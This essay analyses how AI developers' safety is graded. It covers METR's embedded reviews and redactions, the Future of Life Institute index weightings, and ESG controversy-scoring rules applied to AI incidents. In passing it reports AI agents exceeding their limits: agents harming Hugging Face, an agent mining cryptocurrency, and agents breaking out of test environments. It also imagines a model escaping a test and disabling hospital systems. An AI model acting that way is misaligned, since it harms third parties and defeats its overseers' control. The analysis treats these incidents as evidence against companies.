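METR graded how well a company's tests support its claims about risk, which neither a text score nor an incident count measures. Suppose that Calder and Marlow, the two invented companies from earlier, have equally good frameworks and no known incidents, and both say that their models pose little risk. Calder has run tests that would probably have revealed a problem, while Marlow has run only a few easy ones. Both companies would get the same text score and incident count, so a grader would have to examine the tests to tell them apart.

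A scorecard should record METR's view of the claim separately from its view of the evidence. For Anthropic, the entries could be "risk probably low" and "evidence inadequate". Merging them into one grade would hide the main finding, that Anthropic may have been right without having shown it. Anthropic should also get some credit for making an argument detailed enough for reviewers to reject.

Reviewers with inside access can also help with disputes over whether a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a second part of the same document, on the risk that AI could take over much of Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". No outside test could have settled whether they had, because the evidence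 includes data on how Anthropic's own staff work.

Access to private documents mattered here too. Anthropic stated publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

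### The terms of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing access for outside evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Such checks would be very useful to graders, who often can't see whether a company follows its own policies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

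Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. A grader should check which evaluator produced a finding before relying on it, and should not treat an evaluator's silence as evidence in the company's favour if that evaluator can't publish freely.

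In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected a similar comparison by Amodei a month earlier. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's October review, published after this criticism, is a good reason to doubt that social ties keep METR from criticising Anthropic. But the point about authority still holds, because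 METR works at Anthropic by invitation, unlike bank examiners or the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

### How graders can use redacted findings

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest published review of Anthropic. It reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

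Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

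The review with the least access was published without redactions, while the public version of the one with much more access leaves out most of its key evidence. This is partly unavoidable, because reviewers who see more confidential information have more to leave out. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible, since details of how it speeds up research would be valuable to competitors. But readers have to take METR's word for how the redacted evidence supports its conclusion, much as they had to take Anthropic's word before.

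A grader can still use such a conclusion as the opinion of a named expert who has seen the evidence. How much weight it deserves depends on what the evaluator is allowed to disclose about the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is much more reassuring than the statement about Anthropic's research. If an evaluator is not allowed to disclose whether a company redacted something important, a scorecard should give the evaluator's favourable findings very little weight.

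Delays in publication can also keep evidence out of a grade. If an evaluator had finished a critical report in May 2026 and agreed to hold it until late June, the report would have missed the Future of Life Institute's cut-off for evidence, and the company would have been graded without it. Evaluators could publish the date they finished their work, so that graders could see how long the report was held and correct an earlier grade.

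Reviews from inside are also difficult to compare, because each company agrees its own terms with reviewers. The closest equivalent to FAR.AI's shared test is the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. xAI, whose model did worst on FAR.AI's leaderboard, did not take part, so a grader has no comparable findings about it.

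## How rankings change when conduct counts for more

The Future of Life Institute says its index should help people tell "genuine safety measures from empty commitments". How well it does so depends partly on how much documents and conduct each count toward a company's grade. The institute grades the two separately, so anyone can change the weights and see how the rankings change. Giving more weight to harms leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three places, but it can reorder the companies below them.

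### How the institute calculates a grade

The July 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute assigns seven outside experts to grade the domains they know best, so not every expert grades every domain. An expert gives each company one letter grade per domain and can treat some indicators as more important than others, because the institute sets no weights within a domain.

The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score.

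Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators, like Safety Frameworks, or ten, like Information Sharing. If an expert weighted the indicators in a domain equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each Information Sharing indicator 1.7%. The new indicator for major incidents, which shares its domain with eight others, would make up 1.9%.

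In practice, the experts can give incidents much more weight than that. Before the index had an indicator for incidents, the institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that Current Harms grades had dropped considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain then rose from C- to C in July, in the first edition with the indicator.

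### Which domains measure conduct

The Safety Frameworks domain comes closest to grading stated policy. It covers companies' published frameworks and uses SaferAI's list of criteria. Risk Assessment covers the tests companies have carried out, and Current Harms covers outcomes.

The remaining three domains, which make up half of the overall score, mix promises with conduct:

- **Governance & Accountability** covers a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policy, but also how it has treated employees who spoke up. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable and then marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising it.
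- **Existential Safety** covers companies' stated strategies for controlling very advanced AI, along with the safety research they have published and their monitoring of models used internally.
- **Information Sharing** gives credit for signing voluntary commitments and for actually publishing things, such as the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot.

Even Risk Assessment depends heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found no published details of biological or chemical risk tests on the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and all four companies got an F in the domain. Some may have run tests and kept the results private.

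Current Harms is also only partly a record of harm. Four of its nine indicators are sets of standard safety tests, and three others cover watermarks, privacy and whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Only the last two, on incidents and military use, mainly cover real-world events.

### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
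|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
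| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. In December it scored 2.31, so a fall of 0.03 points lowered its grade from C+ to C.

The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, which can hide real differences. For example, it says OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a C+. An F is the least informative grade because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. The calculations below use the lowest score each letter allows, so their results are approximate.

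### Moving weight from frameworks to harms

The simplest way to see the effect of conduct is to set the other four domains aside and blend a company's grade for its framework with its grade for harms. If *w* is the share of the weight given to harms, then

score = (1 − *w*) × frameworks grade + *w* × harms grade.

Meta has 1.7 for its framework and 0.7 for harms, so its score is 1.7 − *w*. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have 0.7 for their frameworks and 1.7 for harms, so each scores 0.7 + *w*. All three companies score 1.2 when *w* is 0.5. If harms count for more than half of the score, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share fourth place and Meta drops to sixth.

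xAI falls behind much sooner. Its score is 1.0 − *w*, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud catch up with it when harms count for only 15%. These are the scores at the points where companies meet:

| Company | Frameworks only | Harms 15% | Harms 50% | Harms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| OpenAI | 2.30 | 2.26 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
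| Meta | 1.70 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Z.ai | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| xAI | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anthropic stays first as conduct counts for more. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks, and it disappears when only harms count. In that case, xAI and Mistral tie for last, although only xAI has a framework.

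The meeting points are approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Depending on where the true domain scores fall within their letter grades, Meta could meet Z.ai when harms count for anywhere from 35% to 65%. For xAI, the meeting point could be anywhere from almost zero to about 38%.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also get 0.7 for Safety Frameworks without having published one, because they signed commitments and have dedicated safety teams. If a missing framework earned no points, the two companies would tie with Meta when conduct counts for 63% of the grade, and with xAI when it counts for 37%.

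### How good the evidence on harms is

The evidence for Meta's drop is weaker than the table suggests. The institute had no results for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, on any of the four sets of safety tests, so the reviewers had to grade Meta on the other five indicators. One reviewer cited the $375 million verdict in New Mexico, which is weak evidence about Meta's AI.

Z.ai's rise depends much more on tests. Its GLM 5.1 model scored 94%, the highest of the eight models tested, on AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses 5,694 inappropriate requests. But Z.ai releases its flagship model's weights without protection against tampering, so users could train the model to stop refusing. The institute's list of incidents for Z.ai may be short because fewer people have looked for them. Meta and Z.ai swap places partly because reviewers judged them on different kinds of evidence.

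The F for xAI is easier to defend. The reviewers pointed to Grok's sexualised images of people, including minors, which are strong evidence of harm. The test results don't explain the grade, because xAI's model has the same average as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three of the four sets of tests and did better than Gemini on the fourth. Two of Google's averages look doubtful, since one appears to leave out a zero on a test for social bias and the other is lower than all four of the scores it combines. Correcting them would still not explain why Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F.

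New evidence could also push Google DeepMind out of the top three. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro is cheap to jailbreak, but this finding came too late for the July index. If reviewers had lowered Google DeepMind's harms grade to a D because of it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would overtake the company once harms counted for more than 65% of the blend. But FAR.AI did not test those two companies' models, so it would be unfair to treat their current grades as proof of better safeguards.

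### Counting companies' own tests as conduct

Running a safety test is conduct too. A grader could therefore define conduct as the average of Risk Assessment and Current Harms. These are the scores for conduct alone under each definition:

| Company | Harms only | Tests and harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 0.70 | 1.00 |
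| Z.ai | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Meta now keeps fourth place however much conduct counts, because it scores higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on both frameworks (1.7 to 0.7) and conduct (1.0 to 0.85). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud now catch up with xAI when conduct makes up about 38% of the blend, compared with 15% before, and xAI finishes level with DeepSeek.

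The definition of conduct therefore matters as much as its weight. Giving conduct more weight can move Meta from fourth to sixth if conduct means only harms, but not if it also includes tests, unless harms make up more than about 57% of the conduct score. Above that share, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would score higher than Meta on conduct.

The two conduct domains, Risk Assessment and Current Harms, produce different rankings because their grades don't agree very closely. Their correlation across the nine companies is 0.60, where 1 means that grades rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no linear relationship. Safety Frameworks has a correlation of 0.70 with Current Harms and 0.95 with Risk Assessment. These figures are rough because they come from only nine companies and rounded letter grades, but a company's Safety Frameworks grade predicts its Risk Assessment grade better than its Current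 Harms grade does.

One explanation is that companies with good frameworks test more carefully. Another is that the same companies publish detailed frameworks and detailed test reports, so scores in both domains partly reflect openness. Both probably apply. Meta, for instance, published a long report on Muse Spark. According to the report, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers without safeguards, and safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. That is useful evidence about conduct, and Z.ai published nothing comparable.

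The institute called stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for safety practice, referring mainly to leaders' public statements. But its own grades suggest that a company's safety framework is a fairly good guide to how much testing the company reports, and a weaker guide to how much harm its products do.

Counting tests as conduct makes sense for severe risks, because a company that looks for dangerous abilities before a launch is behaving better than one that has only been lucky so far. A reader choosing a chatbot for a teenager may reasonably care more about harms. A scorecard with separate grades for tests and harms would serve readers with either concern better than an average of the two.

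Meta's lead under the broader definition is also small enough for rounding to matter. Z.ai's six letters add up to 3.4 points, but its overall score of 0.88 implies a total of about 5.3, or 1.9 more. The three letters above an F can account for at most 0.9 of that difference, so the three Fs must be worth nearly a full point in total. If a third of that point belonged to Risk Assessment, Z.ai's conduct score would be about 1.0, the same as Meta's minimum. Meta's letters also understate its scores, so it may still be ahead. The institute could settle the question by publishing the domain averages.

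### What it would take to change the full ranking

These blends leave out half or more of the index. The published ranking is much harder to change, because the companies near the top also score better in the other domains.

If a grader doubles the weights of both Risk Assessment and Current Harms and keeps everything else the same, all nine companies stay in the same order. Meta's lead over Z.ai shrinks only from 0.44 to 0.37. This calculation uses the published overall scores, with letter-grade values for the extra weight.

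Z.ai would tie with Meta only if the grader gave Current Harms more than three and a half times the weight of any other domain. Harms would then account for about 42% of the overall score, compared with 17% now. Some readers might want that much emphasis on harm, but a reader who thinks the institute slightly undervalues conduct would have no reason to expect a different order.

### Why xAI fell from fourth to seventh

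xAI's overall score slipped from 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition to 1.17 that December, and it was fourth both times. By July 2026 it had dropped to 0.65 and seventh place. The December grades come from the Future of Life Institute's winter edition:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | C | D | −0.17 |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F | −0.17 |
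| Risk Assessment | D | D- | −0.05 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | −0.05 |
| Current Harms | F | F | 0 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | 0 |

Changes in letter grades account for 0.43 points of the 0.52-point fall, and the rest can't be traced because the grades are rounded. More than three quarters of the 0.43 points comes from Information Sharing and Governance.

Current Harms had no visible effect on xAI's overall score, even though people used Grok to make millions of sexualised images between the two editions. xAI already had an F in Current Harms in December, and F is the lowest grade. Its score may have fallen within the F range, but that could have lowered its overall score by at most about 0.12 points, less than a quarter of the total fall.

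A likelier cause is that xAI disclosed less. It completed the institute's survey for the December edition but skipped it in July for the first time since the index began. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. The survey also asks about whistleblowing policies, which are part of Governance, so xAI may have lost marks in both domains by not answering.

The reviewers may have become stricter as well. DeepSeek and Z.ai also went from a D to an F in Governance, and DeepSeek lost a full point in Information Sharing, just as xAI did. It would be a coincidence if all these companies had become worse by the same amount in seven months. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, which could have changed the average grade even if the companies had not changed.

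xAI's rank also depended on its competitors. If it had kept its December score of 1.17, it would have come fifth in July, because Meta had risen from 1.10 to 1.32. The other two places come from xAI's own fall, which took it below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Restoring its old grade in either Information Sharing or Governance would leave it seventh, with 0.82. Restoring both would give it 0.98 and fifth place.

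xAI dropped three places after the Grok scandal, but the domain grades suggest that its silence contributed more to the drop than the scandal did.

### A ranking that credits only public traces

Another way to reduce the value of promises is to credit them only when they leave evidence that outsiders can inspect. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* does this in its AI Pluralism Index, which measures how far the people affected by an AI system can influence its goals, data, safeguards and use. That is a different subject from safety, but the index's rules for evidence could also work in a safety scorecard.

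The index has four equally weighted parts: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. A company gets no credit for a statement of principles without a mechanism behind it, or for an advisory body that has no published members, schedule or output. To get full credit, it must publish a document that identifies who decides, describes the process and records the results. A language counts as supported only if at least three of the following are available in it: the interface, the help pages, the policies and a way to appeal.

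Mushkani also handles missing evidence more openly than most scorecards. The index has a low score that counts every unknown as zero, a middle score that leaves unknowns out, and a high score that counts every unknown as a pass. It also reports coverage, the share of indicators with evidence.

The pilot results use the middle score. OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1, and Anthropic scored 0.20. Mistral and Google DeepMind both scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta and Alibaba Cloud scored about 0.14. Compared with the Future of Life Institute's ranking, OpenAI and Anthropic have swapped places, and Mistral is close to Google DeepMind instead of last.

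These differences are weak evidence that either ranking is wrong. The rankings have different subjects, and Mushkani's evidence ends in September 2025, about eight months before the institute's. Coverage was also low, at about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If those shares were the same in all four parts, OpenAI's lowest possible score would be 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13, and its highest would add the unknown 60% to reach 0.73. Anthropic's range would be 0.06 to 0.78, so the missing evidence could easily reverse their order.

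The same rules would change some of the institute's grades. Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of their whistleblowing policies through the survey, and reviewers gave them some credit for it. Under Mushkani's rules, they would have to publish the actual policies to get that credit. Companies would then have a reason to release the original documents, which journalists and employees could check.

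However, a company could still publish paperwork for a process it rarely uses, a risk that Mushkani acknowledges. The rules are also poorly suited to recording misconduct. A news report can't change a company's score unless a primary document supports it, and the index does not penalise incidents that companies disclose. A safety scorecard could use these rules to award points for good practice, but it would need court records, outside tests and independent counts of harm to decide when to deduct points.

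## How ESG ratings use company controversies

Investors tried to distinguish companies' promises from their conduct long before anyone graded AI developers. Many use ESG ratings, which score a company on environmental, social and governance matters such as pollution, working conditions and board independence. These ratings are based mostly on companies' own reports. To catch what companies leave out, rating firms also track "controversies", which are reported cases of harm or misconduct such as an oil spill, a bribery investigation or a fatal product defect.

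The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) publishes one such rating. According to its July methodology, LSEG (2026) bases its main score on 186 measures taken from annual reports, company websites and similar documents. Some are numbers, such as emissions, and others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a policy on using water efficiently. A company gets a 1 if it has published such a policy and a 0 if it has published nothing. Like SaferAI's grading of safety frameworks, this method can reward a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it.

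LSEG's controversies score counts bad news about a company on 23 topics, from child labour to tax fraud. A company can lose points whether or not it had promised to avoid the problem. LSEG says it uses controversies to "verify companies' actions against commitments", but the score measures conduct and its outcomes, not whether a company did what it promised.

### Deciding how serious a case is

Among the large providers, MSCI has the most explicit rules for judging a single case. MSCI (2026) first asks how bad the harm was and how far it spread, and combines the answers like this:

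| Harm | Low spread | Limited spread | Extensive spread | Extremely widespread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Moderate | Severe | Very severe | Very severe |
| Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| Medium | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Severe |
| Minimal | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Moderate |

MSCI counts deaths as very serious harm and a case that affects more than 1,000 people as extremely widespread. It raises the severity by one level if the victims belong to an especially vulnerable group, or if the company tried to cover up what happened or punished workers who spoke out.

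MSCI then gives the case a score, where lower is worse. A very severe case starts at 0, a severe one at 1, a moderate one at 4 and a minor one at 6. MSCI adds one point if the company was only indirectly involved, one if it has partly resolved the case, and two if the case is concluded. A company with no cases scores 10. A score of 0 gets a red flag, a score of 1 an orange flag, and a score of 2 to 4 a yellow flag.

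Grok's sexualised images show how these rules might work for an AI developer. The images probably affected well over 1,000 people, so if MSCI called the harm serious, the case would be severe. If it also treated the children in the images as a vulnerable group, the case would become very severe. xAI would then score 0 and get a red flag while the case was ongoing. However, MSCI normally treats a company as indirectly involved when third parties misuse its product. If it accepted xAI's first response, which blamed users, the score would be 1 and the flag would be orange. Anyone using this rule in a safety scorecard would need to define when a user's request counts as misuse and when the developer should have refused it.

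MSCI's scale is less suitable for near misses. MSCI generally rates harm as minimal when the damage is still in the future or undefined. Even if such harm threatened an enormous number of people, MSCI would rate the case only moderate, which means a yellow flag at worst unless there were aggravating circumstances. The limited data that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face would count, but the damage the agents might have done would add little to the rating. The Future of Life Institute's incident indicator suits AI better because it includes potential harm.

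Morningstar Sustainalytics, another large provider, puts cases into five categories, with Category 5 the worst. According to its *Controversy Ratings Research FAQ For Companies* (2025), analysts group related incidents into an "event", then assess its impact on people and the environment and estimate what it could cost the company. Sustainalytics' *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025) lists four factors in the impact assessment: the gravity of the harm, its spread, what has been done to repair it, and how much of it the company was responsible for.

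These two assessments can give very different results. Suppose a chatbot contributes to several deaths, but its developer can easily pay any likely damages. The impact would be high and the risk could be low, especially as analysts consider the company's financial health. Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025) announced that from September 2025 the firm's main rating would use only the risk assessment. That is reasonable for investors, who want to know whether they might lose money, but someone grading AI safety should borrow the impact assessment, because their concern is whether the company endangers other people.

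RepRisk, a data provider that specialises in controversies, ignores what companies say about themselves. It searches more than 150,000 outside sources in 30 languages, including newspapers, regulators and social media. It rates each incident by its severity, the influence of the source that reported it, and whether the problem is new for that company. Severity depends partly on whether the cause was an accident, negligence, intent or a systematic practice. AI scorecards could use this distinction too. For example, OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had seen warning signs, so negligence is a better description than accident.

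A rule that ignores all company disclosures would work less well for AI developers. It would exclude flattering descriptions of safety work, but also system cards and the paper in which Alibaba's researchers described their cryptocurrency-mining agent. RepRisk could still pick up an admission once a newspaper reported it, but the record would then depend on which admissions journalists chose to cover.

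### What one scandal costs under LSEG's rule

LSEG doesn't judge how serious each controversy is. It counts a company's controversies for the year and adjusts the count for the company's size. It then ranks the company against others in its industry that also had controversies. The formula is

controversies score = (companies with a worse record + half of the companies with the same record, including this one) ÷ companies with controversies.

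LSEG expresses the result as a percentage and gives 100 to companies without controversies.

If a company's controversies score is lower than its main score, LSEG averages the two. Otherwise, the main score stays the same. For example, a company with a main score of 80 and a controversies score of 30 gets (80 + 30) ÷ 2 = 55. If its controversies score were 85, it would keep its 80. This rule remains in the July 2026 methodology.

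Suppose that Calder, the invented AI developer from earlier, scores 80 for an excellent safety framework. Then one of its models escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and several patients die. If Calder's controversies score were 30, its overall score would be 55. On LSEG's letter scale, it would fall from an A- to a B-, and LSEG describes a B as "good relative ESG performance".

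But Calder might not get a 30. Because LSEG counts events and compares them with those at other companies, the same incident could lead to any of these scores:

| Other AI developers that year | Calder's controversies score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, all of Calder's size, have at least two controversies each | 95 | 80 |
| None has a controversy | 50 | 65 |
| Nine, all of Calder's size, have one controversy each | 50 | 65 |
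| One, in a larger size class, has one controversy | 25 | 52.5 |

In the first row, Calder loses nothing for the deaths because its competitors have more controversies, even if theirs are all minor. The third row shows another problem, because if every developer had one disaster in the same year, each would get 50, the same score Calder would get if it alone had one. An industry could therefore become much more dangerous without its average controversies score falling further, as long as all its companies got worse together.

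Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Controversy Ratings Methodology* (2024) included a milder version of this comparison, in which analysts considered, among other things, whether other companies in the sector had similar incidents and whether anything made this case stand out. For AI developers, that could excuse a dangerous practice because it was common, even though an agent that breaks out of its test environment is no safer when a competitor's agent has done the same.

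Averaging also limits how much a scandal can lower a company's score. Even if Calder's controversies score were zero, its combined score would be 40, half of its main score. A developer with no incidents and a framework score of 38 would still rank below it.

### Averaging, caps and flags

Averaging also lets a company regain points by improving its documents. Suppose Marlow, a fictional rival of Calder, has a framework that scores 60 points and no incidents. After the hospital incident, Calder has 55 points and ranks below Marlow. Calder then rewrites its framework, raising the text's score to 95 and its own average to 62.5. Calder again ranks above Marlow, although nothing about the incident has changed.

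A cap would prevent this. A scorecard could say, for instance, that no developer with an unresolved grave incident can score above 50. It could also leave the framework score alone and put a flag next to it:

| Method | Calder after the incident | Calder after rewriting its framework | Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55 | 62.5 | 60 |
| Cap at 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Separate flag | 80, red flag | 95, red flag | 60, no flag |

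A cap does not lower the score of a developer that is already below it, so a company with a framework worth 40 points would keep all 40 after the same incident. Caps also make scores depend heavily on whether the grader calls an incident grave. That one judgement could lower Calder's score by 30 points or leave it unchanged.

A flag loses the least information, but readers who look only at the ranking would still see Calder in first place. MSCI addresses this by attaching consequences to its flags when it screens companies against international standards, such as the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. A company fails the screen if it has a red flag on a subject the standard covers, and goes on a watch list if the flag is orange. A scorecard with separate grades could use flags in the same way. If it publishes one overall ranking, a cap is better than an average, because a well-written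 document should not make up for people's deaths.

LSEG already uses caps in a newer model that it publishes alongside the older one. In LSEG's *ESG Scores and ESG Scores Plus scoring methodology* (2026), a company can't score more than 3 out of 5 for shareholder rights if some of its shares carry more votes than others. These caps mostly concern policies and structures, while controversies lead to a deduction. The deduction is 0.476 times the company's controversies score, which runs from 0 to 5, with 5 the worst, so the most a company can lose is about 2.4 points out of 5.

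A single disaster would rarely lower a company's rating that much. LSEG sorts controversies into ten categories, scores each category and averages the results. One new human rights controversy would give a company about 4.1 out of 5 in that category, but an average of only 0.4 if it had no controversies in the other nine, before LSEG corrects for the company's size. None of the ten categories is specifically about customers' safety or privacy, although the older model covers both. Many of the incidents in AI scorecards would therefore be hard to assign to a category.

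MSCI avoids this dilution by setting a company's overall controversy score by its worst case alone. This works better for rare, severe harms than LSEG's average of ten categories or the Future of Life Institute's average of six domains. However, it gives a company with one very severe case the same score as a company with five.

Controversies can also have a fairly small effect on MSCI's main ESG rating. In an illustration MSCI published in February 2026, a deduction for controversies lowers a company's score for its practices from 9.0 to 7.7. Morningstar Sustainalytics can be harsher. In its guidance, the usual effect on the part of the main rating that covers how a company manages a problem is 25% for a Category 3 event, 25% to 50% for Category 4, and at least 50% for Category 5.

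### When an old case stops counting

All four providers let cases fade, but at different speeds:

| Provider | How a case fades |
|---|---|
| RepRisk | The index stays level for two weeks, then falls to zero within about two years |
| LSEG, older model | A case counts in one financial year, and new developments can count in the next |
| LSEG, newer model | A case loses weight steadily and reaches zero after two years |
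| Sustainalytics | Analysts usually archive an incident after three years without an update |
| MSCI | A very severe case can close three years after the last public criticism and disappears a year later |

When no new controversies appear, RepRisk's index falls fastest at first. A company at 75, in the "extremely high" range, would drop to 25 after four and a half months. RepRisk also publishes each company's highest value from the past two years, so readers can still see that a serious problem occurred. An AI scorecard could do the same by showing a developer's current grade next to its lowest recent one.

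MSCI scores a very severe case 0 if the company was directly involved, and raises the score to 2 when it closes the case. A year later MSCI drops the case, and a company with no other cases goes from 2 to 10. MSCI can close a case after enough time without criticism, even if the company has done nothing about the problem. This suits MSCI's purpose of identifying risks to a company's reputation, but it would be a mistake in a safety scorecard, because a safeguard does not improve when press coverage stops.

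Some decay is still fair, since a developer may replace its models and procedures within a few years. A scorecard could keep an incident at full weight until the developer shows, preferably through an outside test, that it has fixed the cause, and then reduce the weight over two years. Under this rule, the reduction would not have begun when xAI announced its new limits on Grok on 15 January 2026, because people could still make the images in the separate app. Sustainalytics also has a useful exception that lets its analysts keep an old incident on the record indefinitely if it is part of a continuing pattern. This would help with developers that repeatedly publish documentation late.

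### Company size, weak sources and the right of reply

Large companies get more press coverage, which affects ESG ratings much as it affects AI incident records. LSEG's older model multiplies the number of controversies by 0.33 for companies worth at least $10 billion, by 0.67 for other companies worth at least $2 billion, and by 1 for smaller ones. Three controversies at a large company therefore count about as much as one at a small company. RepRisk sets a higher threshold for labeling large multinationals violators of the United Nations' principles for business.

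LSEG illustrates the effect of its size adjustment with two water companies that each had one controversy. The smaller company got a controversies score of 25, which reduced its combined score from 64 to 44. The medium-sized company got a controversies score of 75, which was above its main score of 42, so its combined score stayed at 42. LSEG's method does not factor in which controversy was worse, so the size adjustment alone decided which company ranked higher on controversies.

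For AI scorecards, the number of users is a better basis for this adjustment than market value. LSEG would give the same weight to a developer worth $15 billion and one worth $1 trillion, even if one had fifty times as many users as the other.

Providers also differ in how much evidence they require. MSCI and RepRisk do not check whether an allegation is true. Under MSCI's rules, Anthropic could receive an orange or yellow flag for the reported link between Claude and the school strike in Minab, even if nobody confirmed it. The deaths would make the case severe or very severe, and uncertainty about the company's role would normally only change its involvement from direct to indirect. An unproven allegation belongs in MSCI's assessment because it can damage a company's reputation, but a safety grader cannot use it alone to establish what the company did.

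Sustainalytics has stricter requirements for its two worst categories, 4 and 5. At least two reputable sources from the past three years must support the information, and one must be of a high standard, such as a major news outlet, a court document or the company's own report. Before it moves a company to either category, Sustainalytics emails the company and gives it a chance to respond. Companies should limit their comments to factual errors and relevant updates, and Sustainalytics accepts only public documents as evidence.

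AI graders could adopt this procedure almost unchanged. Under Sustainalytics' rule, Google would have had to publish its additional evaluations of Gemini 3 Deep Think to get any credit for mentioning them. A developer might reasonably refuse to publish details of a weapons-related evaluation, but it could release a redacted summary or let an outside evaluator confirm the result.

### What researchers have found about these ratings

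Past misconduct predicts later misconduct to some extent. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) compared environmental ratings by KLD, then an influential American provider, with companies' conduct in later years. KLD listed each company's "strengths", such as pollution prevention programmes, separately from its "concerns", such as heavy emissions or regulatory penalties. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and to break environmental rules slightly more often, and the differences were statistically significant. The strengths did not accurately predict later pollution or violations.

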